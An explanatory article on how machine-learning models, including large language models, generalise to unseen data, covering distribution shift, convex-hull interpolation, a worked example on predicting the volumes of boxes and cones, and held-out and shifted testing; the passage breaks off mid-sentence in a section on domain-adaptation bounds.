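# Does it work on unseen data? Judging generalisation in supervised learning and in large language models

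## What "unseen data" can mean

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a computer program fits a rule to solved examples. Each example pairs an input with its correct output. In the house-price example of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the input is the area and age of a house (its features), the correct output is the price (the label), and the table of past sales is the training set. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it:

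$$\text{price} = w_1 \cdot \text{area} + w_2 \cdot \text{age} + b$$

Training means searching for values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ that bring the predicted prices as close as possible to the real ones, by a measure such as the squared difference. A neural network works on the same principle, but with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) instead of three.

The model is meant to price houses whose sales are not already in the table, and accurate prediction on such unseen data is usually called generalisation. A house that sold last week in the same town and a castle are both unseen, but a model that prices the house well may price the castle very badly.

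### Expected error under P and under Q

A distribution gives the probability of each possible example, where an example is an input paired with its correct output. The training examples come from the training distribution, P. Classical theory assumes that all later examples also come from P and that every example is drawn independently, meaning that one draw carries no information about the next. Examples that meet both conditions are called independent and identically distributed (IID).

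Let f be the model, x an input, y its correct output, and ℓ(f(x), y) the size of the error on that one example. The expected error under P is the average error over everything P can produce, weighted by how often P produces it:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

If the examples that arrive later come from another distribution, Q, the quantity that matters is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

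The model is the same in both lines, but the difference in weighting alone can change its expected error substantially. For example, a model that estimates the volume of boxes might be off by 1 cubic centimetre on small boxes and by 100 on large ones. If 99 boxes in 100 are small under P, its expected error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. If only half are small under Q, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5, about 25 times as high.

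No one can compute R_P exactly, because no one has every example. The usual practice, which *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes, is a held-out test, which averages the model's error on examples from the same source that were kept out of training. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that this works because, under the IID assumption, the held-out average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new samples. The average therefore estimates R_P, but by itself it puts no limit on R_Q.

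Thomas and his co-authors recall an early case from a handwriting competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. The training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later mixed the two groups across training and test sets to make the MNIST dataset, with no writer appearing in both sets. This removed the difference between training and test data, but it did not show that systems would work on a third group of writers.

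Examples from P are in-distribution, and examples from a different Q are out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews three mathematical theories of generalisation and finds that all three deal with the IID case, and that no guarantees exist in general for OOD data. There can be none without further assumptions, because, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes, no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. OOD success therefore depends on something that P and Q share, and it helps to know what that is.

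### Why language models have no clean split

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The text supplies the labels, because the correct output for each passage is whatever comes next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that pre-training on very large amounts of data produces a base model with general background knowledge, which developers then fine-tune on curated feedback and specialised data. Training after pre-training is called post-training. It consists of both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when "reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer.

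People use such a model by writing a prompt, which may contain instructions alone or instructions with a few worked examples. In a zero-shot test, the model gets no further training and no worked examples.

This way of working doesn't fit the scheme of P and a held-out test in several respects. Developers train the model to continue text, but evaluators test it on law exams and programming problems. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) concludes that the conventional comparison of training and test scores is invalid here. There is also more than one training distribution, so a puzzle can be new relative to the fine-tuning data but not to the web text. Outsiders seldom know what the web text was, and *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) points out that the exact training data are unknown even for most models with downloadable parameters.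 This makes contamination (the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data) hard to rule out.

Time also causes a shift, since developers train models on past text and people use them on later text. Thomas and his co-authors measured the effect by training a separate model of 411 million parameters on each year of three web-text collections and testing it on the other years. Compared with a model trained on the test year, the extra error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when the model was tested on later years than on earlier ones. So even a test on new web text from the same source involves a modest shift, in the direction that produces more error.

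### Four meanings of "unseen"

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that how an evaluator splits data into training and test sets determines which form of generalisation the test measures. Most of what people mean by generalisation falls into four forms. Suppose one model has learned to predict the volumes of cylinders, spheres, and boxes with sides of 1 to 10 cm, and another has learned to choose good chess moves from positions in tournament games.

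| Meaning of "unseen" | Volumes | Board games |
|---|---|---|
| A new example from the same source | A box of 3 × 5 × 7 cm that happens to be missing from the training set | A position from another tournament game |
| A familiar problem in new wording or numbers | The same box as a question about filling a fish tank, with its sides in inches | A familiar position in plain sentences instead of chess notation |
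| A new combination of familiar parts | A silo: a cylinder with half a sphere on top | A position that joins two tactics which the training games contain only separately |
| A new task or rule | A cone | Checkers, on the same board with other pieces, moves and aim |

An ordinary held-out test measures success on new examples from the same source, but not on the kinds of unseen data further down the table. New numbers can fall between the known examples (interpolation) or beyond them (extrapolation). Under the strict definition, a new point is interpolation if it lies within the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, and extrapolation if it lies outside. Handling new combinations is called compositional generalisation. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, define it as the ability to recombine previously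 learned elements systematically, so that new inputs made from them still lead to the correct output. Transfer is the effect that training on one task, such as chess, has on performance at another, such as checkers.

Test designers already use some of these distinctions. *SerenAI* (2026), a paper on systems that track how a described situation changes, warns that splitting data randomly overestimates generalisation when the same templates appear in both training and test sets. It recommends three further test sets: one with unseen vocabulary and rules, one with familiar rules in unfamiliar sequences, and one in which a minimal change to a condition or quantity makes the obvious answer wrong.

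The rows of the table describe how a test item relates to a particular training set, so the same item can belong in different rows for different training sets. Checkers is new to a program trained only on chess, but not to a language model trained on the web, which contains many checkers manuals. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) also distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. A developer who expects a checkers test can prepare for it by writing the rules into the program or adding suitable training games, and the program's success is then partly due to the developer's foresight.

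### Changed inputs and changed rules

The table sorts cases by what a person would call new, but statisticians sort them by which part of the distribution changes. The probability of an example is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often the input x occurs and P(y | x) is the rule for which output is correct given that input.

In a covariate shift the inputs change and the rule stays:

$$Q(x) \neq P(x), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$$

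The boxes that became larger on average are a case of this, since volume was still length times width times height. In a concept shift the rule changes:

$$Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

In pure label shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. Hupkes and her co-authors, who note that this is also called concept shift, give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes the two terms and describes concept shift as a change in the definitions of the labels. The inputs and how they relate to the labels can also change together, as they do between chess and checkers.

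Covariate shifts expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If every training box were a cube, the rule "multiply the length by itself twice" would score perfectly on held-out cubes but fail on boxes with unequal sides. Real datasets contain shortcuts too. Hupkes and colleagues cite earlier findings from two popular datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often get the answer without reading the first sentence, because negation words in the second tended to go with the label "contradiction".

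Under concept shift, the same input has one correct answer in training and a different one in the test, so it is unclear what good generalisation would be or whether the test is fair. A model that receives only a chess position cannot know that knights now move like bishops. With a language model, however, the user can state the new rule in the prompt. The input then consists of the position and the rule, and the correct answer to that longer input has not changed. Because the change of rule is now a change of input, it is reasonable to expect a model to handle it, provided the model reads and applies the instruction.

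These definitions leave a gap for truly novel inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the training and new distributions do not cover the same inputs. If P never produces a cone, then P(y | x) has no value for cones, so the new rule cannot be compared with anything. Whether boxes and cones follow "the same rule" is then a question of geometry, which the training data cannot settle.

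### A matter of degree, and a limit of test error

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 observes that people who argue about generalisation in language models mean different things by the word. The old sense, performance on new samples from the same distribution, no longer covers what people see, because a model will still respond correctly to a completely novel phrasing or a misspelling. shash42 proposes treating generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. For a language model, that depends on how far the request lies from the training data and on how hard the developers have optimised for similar requests. Keeping the exact test questions out of the training data is therefore no longer enough, because developers can train towards a test using only a description of the kind of question it contains.

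The essay contains no measurements, though the smooth year-to-year decline in web text is consistent with its view. A single scale from near to far is probably too simple. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned openly available language models on 128 examples from one inference dataset, SNLI, and tested them on seven others. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on SNLI, 86.0% on the related MNLI dataset and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. They also tracked each model's scores during training and removed the part that SNLI performance explained. After this adjustment, scores on two test sets could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, with no stable pattern. The results suggest that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, but they may not carry over to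 the largest current systems, because the study covered a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue more basically that two language models can have the same test error, even the lowest possible one, and still behave differently beyond the test distribution. Their demonstration uses an artificial language defined by two rules: a string must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a can come after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, and the question is whether a trained model will still follow the first by adding two b's.

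The test error cannot help here. It measures the distance between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q as a sum over strings s,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

and a string that never occurs has p(s) = 0 and contributes nothing. The model may complete "abaa" in any way whatever without affecting its score. In the experiment, a normally trained model kept the numbers equal in 43.7% of such cases, averaged over 20 training runs, against zero for an untrained one. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra term in the training objective, one to encourage the matching rule on these odd prompts and one to discourage it. All three reached the same minimal test error, and their success on the odd prompts differed widely.

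In real text, almost no prompt has a probability of exactly zero, so Reizinger and colleagues also give a proof for prompts that are merely very rare. They start with a text distribution for which learning a task from examples in the prompt works, then construct another that lacks this ability but is arbitrarily close to the first by the measure above. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would ever produce it. They credit the 43.7% to inductive biases, the leanings that a model's architecture and training procedure give it towards some solutions over others. A model with low test error may therefore do well or badly out of distribution, and the way to find out is to test it there directly.

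### What a claim has to state

Others can check the claim "it works on unseen data" once the person making it names the training data, the new data and the measure of success.

A description of the training data should cover every stage, including fine-tuning and any worked examples in the prompt. If nobody outside the company knows what the data contain, researchers should say so. Hupkes and her co-authors use the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. The description of the new data has to include how they differ from the old, whether in the inputs, the rule linking inputs to outputs, or both. Hupkes and her co-authors also offer an evaluation card, a small form on which researchers mark the type of generalisation, the kind of shift, its source and the stages between which it occurs. The result on PAWS suggests that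 testing on one new dataset is not enough.

The measure of success needs as much care, because an average can hide a group of cases on which the model always fails. A model may also decline to answer, so *SerenAI* asks for both the share of questions answered and the share of correct answers. A checkable claim about the volume model might be that, after training on 10,000 boxes with sides of 1 to 10 cm, it estimates the volume of boxes with sides of 10 to 20 cm to within 5% in at least 95 cases out of 100.

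## Deciding whether a new case lies inside the training data: the volume of shapes

The volume of shapes makes a good test case, because the true rule is known and anyone can compute the error. Suppose a neural network learns to predict the volumes of boxes from their length, width and height (a, b and c). All the training boxes have sides between 1 and 10 cm. The network never sees the formula a × b × c, only measurements and volumes. Someone then gives it four new cases:

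| New case | Every measurement in range? | Inside the convex hull? | What has changed | Predicted volume (cm³) | True volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 × 5 × 7 box | Yes | Yes | Nothing | About 105 | 105 |
| A cube of side 20 | No | No | The inputs (covariate shift) | About 4000 | 8000 |
| A 2 × 5 × 10 box, after training on cubes only | Yes | No | The inputs (covariate shift) | 8, 125 or 1000, among others | 100 |
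| A cone 6 wide and 10 high, when shape is not an input | Yes | Yes | The rule (concept shift) | About 360 | 94 |

The predictions are idealised, and a real network would only come near them.

### New boxes in the familiar range

If 10,000 training boxes have sides spread evenly between 1 and 10 cm, their convex hull fills almost the whole range of measurements, except thin slivers at the corners. The 3 × 5 × 7 box lies well inside the hull, so predicting its volume is interpolation. An ordinary held-out test is enough if the new boxes come from the same source as the training boxes.

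The hull describes only the inputs, so a network can still get the volume of a shape inside it wrong. A cube of side 4 lies halfway between cubes of side 2 and side 6. The average of their volumes, 8 and 216, is 112, but the true volume is 64. The network still has to fit the curve between the known cubes, which is easy when there are many examples nearby.

### A cube of side 20

Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A network of such units can only approximate a curve with connected straight pieces. Between 1 and 10 cm, training produces enough bends to follow the true volume closely, but beyond 10 cm there are no examples to produce more.

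Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a precise version of this. Take an input at distance t from the origin in some direction v, and move it a further distance h the same way. As t grows, the change in the network's prediction f approaches a fixed multiple of h:

$$f(tv + hv) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v \cdot h$$

Outside the training range, each further step of the same length in the same direction changes the network's prediction by about the same amount. The proof of this covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The predictions often straightened out close to the training data.

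For cubes the true rule is a³. At side 10 the volume is 1000 and the slope is 3a² = 300 cm³ per extra centimetre. A network that matches both values at side 10 and then continues in a straight line predicts, for side 20,

$$1000 + 300 \times 10 = 4000$$

which is half the true volume. The error builds up gradually. At side 11 the straight line gives 1300 instead of 1331, about 2% too low. It is 26% too low at side 15 and 74% too low at side 30. The formula for the volume is the same at every size, so this is a covariate shift.

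### The same cube with logarithms

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log V = \log a + \log b + \log c$$

A linear model that predicts the logarithm of the volume from the logarithms of the sides needs only to learn the weights 1, 1 and 1. For the large cube it computes 3 × log₁₀ 20 ≈ 3.903, which is the logarithm of 8000. The cube is still outside the training data, since log₁₀ 20 is about 1.301 and the largest training value is 1. The prediction is correct because the rule is now linear, so the same weights also work outside the training data.

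A ReLU network could replace the linear model, but the data need to be centred first. Xu and her co-authors proved that such a network learns a linear rule everywhere, given enough examples, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The logarithms of sides from 1 to 10 run from 0 to 1, so they all lie on one side of the origin. Subtracting 0.5 from each input and 1.5 from the output centres the data and leaves the rule unchanged. In their experiments with linear rules, errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions, but much larger when some inputs had only one sign or one input never varied.

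The logarithms work because the person who chose them already knew that volume is a product. They would make predictions worse for the total length of a box's edges, 4(a + b + c), which is linear in the measurements themselves but not in their logarithms.

Xu and colleagues found the same effect in a harder problem, predicting how objects move under each other's gravity. Networks that received each object's mass, position and velocity did badly on unseen masses and distances. They then supplied, for each pair of objects, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This left the networks only linear steps to learn, and predictions outside the training range improved even though the new input added no information. Within the range the better inputs made less difference, so their value could easily go unnoticed in a held-out test.

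A designer can also build the right operation into the network. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic rules well, but four-layer versions did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

### Training on cubes only

With only cubes in the training set, b³ and c³ fit as perfectly as the shortcut a³ and the true rule abc. For a 2 × 5 × 10 box, a³, b³, c³ and abc give 8, 125, 1000 and 100. This combination of sides is new, even though each side is within the training range and each length may be as common among the new boxes as it was among the cubes. The cubes all lie on the straight line from 1 × 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 × 10, so their convex hull is part of that line, and the box is far from it. This is also a covariate shift, but checking each measurement separately would not detect it.

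Logarithms do not help here, because with only cubes in the training data, any three weights that add up to 3 fit, including 3, 0 and 0, which is the rule a³. A linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and adjusts them step by step will reach 1, 1 and 1, because the three inputs are equal in every cube, and it will get the box right. That success comes from the training procedure. If the labels had been the cube of the height instead of the volume, the training data would have been identical, and the same procedure would have given the wrong answer for the box.

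Xu and her co-authors point out that image collections with shortcuts have the same kind of gap. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the collection contains no camels on grass.

### Cylinders and cones measured like boxes

The measurements of a cylinder or cone can look exactly like those of a box. Suppose someone enters the diameter d as both length and width, and then the height h. The network applies the box rule, d²h, but the true volumes are

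$$V_{\text{cylinder}} = \frac{\pi}{4}\,d^2h, \qquad V_{\text{cone}} = \frac{\pi}{12}\,d^2h$$

The box rule therefore overestimates the volume of every cylinder by 27% and gives 3.8 times the true volume for every cone. For a cone 6 cm wide and 10 cm high, it gives 360 cm³ instead of 94 cm³. The network receives the same three numbers for this cone as for a 6 × 6 × 10 box, so no model with these inputs can be right about both objects. This is a concept shift, because the inputs are familiar but the correct output is different.

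Adding shape as a fourth input would at least record the difference. But if every training object is a box, that input never varies, and the data contain no information about its effect.

Another representation divides the space around the object into small cells and records 1 for each filled cell and 0 for each empty one. The volume of a box, cylinder or cone is then the number of filled cells times the volume of one cell, so a model that had learned to count filled cells would get the cone approximately right. Going from boxes to cones is therefore a concept shift for a model given three measurements, but a covariate shift for a model given cells. However, a 10 cm cube divided into cells half a centimetre wide needs 8,000 inputs, and with that many the convex hull becomes a poor guide.

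### Why the hull is almost always too small

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. They state a theorem for N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions:

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} P(\text{new point in hull}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 2^{d/2}/d \\ 0 & \text{if } N < 2^{d/2}/d \end{cases}$$

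For d = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ points.

This number is far too low. The cited 1988 proof concerns a different event, that at least one point in a set lies in the hull of the others. A set of N points gives N chances for this to happen, so it becomes likely at a much smaller N than is needed for a particular new point to be likely to lie inside the hull.

A better estimate comes from the known fact that the hull of N points fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume (used in Sidorov, 2018, *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*). If each training point is given a smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the large ball's centre to that point, the smaller balls together cover the hull. Each has at most half the large ball's radius, and therefore at most 1/2^d of its volume. In 100 dimensions, a new point has an even chance of being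 inside the hull only if N is at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. With the 1.1 × 10¹³ points of the stated theorem, its chance is below 1 in 10¹⁷.

Even 2⁹⁹ is only a lower limit, and the number that would actually be enough depends on how the data are spread. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give formulas for the sample size at which the hull captures nearly everything. The formulas are exact only as the dimension grows without limit, but they indicate the scale at 100 dimensions:

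| Training points | Threshold | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in a ball | d^((d+1)/2) | About 10¹⁰¹ |
| From a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution | e^(d/2) | About 5 × 10²¹ |
| Random corners of a cube, with new points anywhere in the cube | (2/√e)^d | About 2 × 10⁸ |

Balestriero and his co-authors are therefore right about ordinary image collections, which contain at most about a million pictures, each with thousands of dimensions. The mistake in their theorem makes their case look weaker than it is.

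They also tested the objection that real images vary in only a few ways, so the true number of dimensions is small. They sampled points from a curve that bends through many dimensions, although a single number specifies each point on it. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve.

Adding an input that carries no new information can put a new case outside the convex hull of the training data without making the task harder. For example, if the only input is the side of a cube, a cube of side 4 lies between cubes of side 2 and side 6. If the surface area, 6a² for a cube of side a, is added as a second input, the three cubes become the points (2, 24), (4, 96) and (6, 216). The midpoint between the first and the last is (4, 120), so the cube of side 4 no longer lies between the other two. All cubes lie on a curve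 that bends upwards, so a cube of a new size is outside the hull no matter how many others the training set contains.

The results for real images were similar. Balestriero and his co-authors took the 512 numbers that a trained image network, ResNet-18, computes for each picture in the ImageNet collection, and tested random selections of them. With 10 of the numbers, about 90% of test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. An image that lies in the hull on all 512 numbers also lies in it on any 30 of them, so the share for all 512 cannot be higher than 1%.

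### Closeness instead of membership

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull should be computed in the space the network effectively uses. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and the objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. He then took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, just before the output, and trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress them into fewer numbers and reconstruct them from those. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space almost all test images lay inside the hull.

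This doesn't refute Balestriero and colleagues, because the test images were outside the hull in the 128-number layer itself. Similarly, the same cubes are inside the hull when described by side alone and outside it when described by side and surface area. Since a researcher can usually find a description that gives either answer, hull membership alone is weak evidence of whether a model will succeed.

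Bonnasse-Gahot's other result is more useful in practice. When he compressed the layer to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, which let him compare the two groups. The closer a test image was to its nearest training image, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, whether or not it was inside the hull. Once he accounted for this distance, being inside the hull made little difference to accuracy, and the effect was inconsistent across networks. With some distance measures, the pattern did not appear for the weakest networks, plain feedforward ones trained on CIFAR-10. He limits the conclusion to simple models like those he tested.

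Distance from the training data can matter more than whether a case lies inside the hull. Suppose the training cubes have sides of 1 to 3 cm and 8 to 10 cm, with nothing between. A cube of side 5 cm is inside the hull, but if the network bridges the gap with a straight line, it predicts 221 cm³, 77% above the true 125 cm³. A cube of side 10.5 cm is outside the hull, but the straight line beyond side 10 cm gives 1150 cm³ instead of 1158 cm³, an error of less than 1%. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) describe this possibility but still expect points outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases.

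In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image was from the hull. Every image was outside it, both in raw pixels and in a 64-number layer of a trained ResNet. In pixels, the farthest image was about 3,500 units from the hull, which is 26% of the hull's diameter of 13,621 and 72% of the average distance between two training images. Random points would have been much farther away, so he calls the task moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set. He distinguishes this from leaving that scope, as when a classifier of shoes has to find tumours in liver scans.

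*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) reports that a test image has to change significantly to reach the hull, and that the changes affect the objects in the picture, which suggests that such distances are not just a harmless side effect of having many dimensions. But pixel distance is a crude measure of difficulty. Yousefzadeh himself notes that changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way in pixel space, even though it is still a picture of a cat. Distance is informative only if the representation puts cases with similar answers close together.

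### New sizes and new shapes in buildings

Architects face a practical version of the box problem when they estimate how much energy a planned building will use. In *Extrapolation with Machine Learning Based Early-Stage Energy Prediction Models*, Singh and Smith (2023) tested new sizes and new shapes separately. They trained two kinds of network on 5,000 simulated office buildings, whose plans were simple boxes or shaped like a T, U or L. One network received only numbers, such as floor area, volume and the ratio of surface to volume. The other, a convolutional network, which scans a grid for local patterns, also received a three-dimensional grid of cells marked as building or empty space.

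The table gives the convolutional network's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on three of the test sets, each with 50 buildings:

| Test buildings | Error (kWh per square metre per year) |
|---|---|
| Familiar shapes, all numbers within the training range | 0.38 |
| Some new shapes, all numbers within the training range | 1.1 |
| Some new shapes, numbers up to about 10% outside the range | 2.1 |

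New shapes alone almost tripled the error, even though checking the numbers against the training range would not have flagged these buildings. Their surface-to-volume ratios ran from 0.32 to 0.62, inside the training range of 0.31 to 0.64. When the shapes were new and the numbers also fell outside the training range by up to about 20%, the error rose to 2.5.

The convolutional network did better than the network that received only numbers, which had an error of 3.3 on the last test set in the table. This fits the argument for describing a shape with cells rather than three measurements, since a ratio of surface to volume cannot show which wall shades another. But the grid did not remove the problem, because the network still had to learn from examples how shape affects energy use, and it had seen only 17 basic configurations. With 50 buildings in each test set, small differences between the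 errors mean little, but the rise from 0.38 to 1.1 is large.

### Checking a new case

The following steps apply to a new box and to most other inputs.

1. Choose the representation. List what the model receives, and look for two objects that have the same inputs but different correct answers, such as the cone and the 6 × 6 × 10 box. If there are any, add the missing information. If the form of the rule is known, use inputs that make it simple, as logarithms do for products.

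2. Check the range. Compare each input with the smallest and largest values in the training data. For a language model, the length of the prompt is one such value. This takes seconds and catches the cube of side 20, but it misses the 2 × 5 × 10 box after training on cubes.

3. Check joint coverage, meaning whether the training data contain similar combinations of inputs. With few inputs and many examples, the convex hull is a reasonable test. The new point x is inside if there are weights αᵢ for the training points xᵢ such that

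$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = x, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0$$

Standard linear-programming software can find such weights or prove that none exist. Barbiero and colleagues used this method in a study of 109 datasets. They warn that it is useless when there are more inputs than examples, because the hull is then flat and new points almost always fall outside it. In that case, one can instead count the training examples that resemble the new case in all the important inputs at once, though there may be very few. If 30% of the examples are similar in each input and the inputs are independent, 2.7% are similar in three inputs and only about 6 in a million in ten.

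4. Measure the distance to the nearest training examples in the chosen representation. A number such as 3,500 means nothing by itself, so compare it with the distances for held-out examples, and plot the model's error on those examples against their distance. If the new case is farther away than any of them, the held-out error is no evidence about it.

5. Check whether the rule still holds. The inputs cannot settle this, so it takes either knowledge of the subject or some new cases with known answers. The cone passes the checks of range, coverage and distance if its shape is not an input. Filling it with water and measuring the volume would reveal the error at once.

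## Testing a supervised model on held-out data and on shifted data

The checks on a new box or cone show whether it resembles the training data, but not how often the model is right. Measuring accuracy requires cases with known answers. The first test uses cases held out from training, and the second uses cases from the setting where people will rely on the model.

### The held-out test

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but its true accuracy on the training distribution may be somewhat higher or lower, since another 1,000 cases would give a slightly different count. Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference. If â is the measured accuracy, a the true accuracy and n the number of independent test cases, then

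$$P(|\hat a - a| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{2000}} \approx 0.043$$

So with 1,000 cases, we can estimate the accuracy to within about 4.3 points, which here means between 85.7% and 94.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The inequality holds for every model and every distribution, so its margin is conservative. For the same 1,000 cases, the usual approximation for a proportion gives a margin of 1.9 points at 90% accuracy.

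The developers also have to finalise the model before they look at the test results. If they test 100 models and report the best score, that score may be high by chance. A margin of error that covers all 100 scores at once is 6.4 points, and it assumes that no test result influenced the design of a later model.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) call the guarantee from held-out testing narrow in *Accuracy on the Line*, because it covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution as the held-out data.

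### Random splits that leak

The simplest way to get held-out cases is to shuffle the data and set some aside. This gives misleading results when the data contain groups of similar cases. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 small images of tissue, 100 from each of 10 patients. After a random split, nearly every patient has images in both the training set and the test set. The model can then do well by recognising a patient's tissue, which won't help with new patients. Near-duplicate photographs and neighbouring days in a record of prices or weather cause the same problem.

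Leakage also makes the margin of error too small. In the extreme case, the model gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, so the data contain only 10 independent cases. Hoeffding's margin for 10 cases is 43 points.

The remedy is to decide what the model should cope with (new patients, say, or later years) and to assign each patient or year as a whole to one side. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts, split their data this way:

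| Data | Split by | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | Hospital | Other hospitals |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera | Other cameras, with their own backgrounds and light |
| Satellite images | Date | Images from 2016 on, after training on images from before 2013 |
| Molecules | Scaffold (a group with similar structure) | Other structures |
| Product reviews | Reviewer | Other customers |

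The choice of split can change the result a lot. For the molecules, the task was to predict 128 kinds of biological activity. The model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks active molecules above inactive ones, was 34.4% with a random split and 27.2% with a split by scaffold. The two tests contain different molecules, so the comparison is imperfect, but Koh and colleagues think it understates the gap. Many molecules in the random test set shared their scaffold with no other molecule, so their scaffolds were new to the model even in that test.

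Even a clean split can leave hints about the answers in the layout of the data. Another WILDS dataset contains images of cells that received one of 1,108 genetic treatments. The laboratory always kept the treatments in the same four groups of 277, so a model that identifies the group can rule out three-quarters of the treatments without getting any better at recognising their effects on cells. Leading entrants in an earlier competition on the same data used this grouping, which is one reason their scores were almost perfect. Koh and colleagues advise against exploiting the grouping because doing so does not improve performance on new data.

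### The shifted test

As with the small and large boxes, a different mixture of cases is enough to make a model do worse. Suppose it is right in 95% of cases from group A and 60% of cases from group B. If a share p of all cases comes from B, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\cdot 95\% + p\cdot 60\%$$

When B makes up 5% of cases, this gives 93.25%. When B makes up half, it gives 77.5%.

A held-out test of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 from group B, and Hoeffding's margin for 50 cases is 19 percentage points. Testers who care about B need to collect more cases from it than a random sample would contain, and report its accuracy separately. They can then calculate the overall accuracy for any mixture of the two groups.

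The calculation doesn't work for a group C that was missing from the data. To estimate performance on new groups, testers have to keep whole groups out of training. If they also want to adjust the model's settings with shifted data, they need at least two such groups, one for the adjustments and another only for the final test. WILDS follows this plan.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot show

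Labelled cases from a new setting are often expensive, while unlabelled ones cost little. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error in a new setting that relies on unlabelled data as far as possible. It applies to models that answer yes or no. Call the training setting the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the limit for a model h from a family of models H is

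$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The model's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two, and the combined error of the best single model for both.

The second term is the largest difference, over all pairs of models from the family, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Calculating it requires no labels. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The term is smaller when the two are harder to tell apart.

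The last term is

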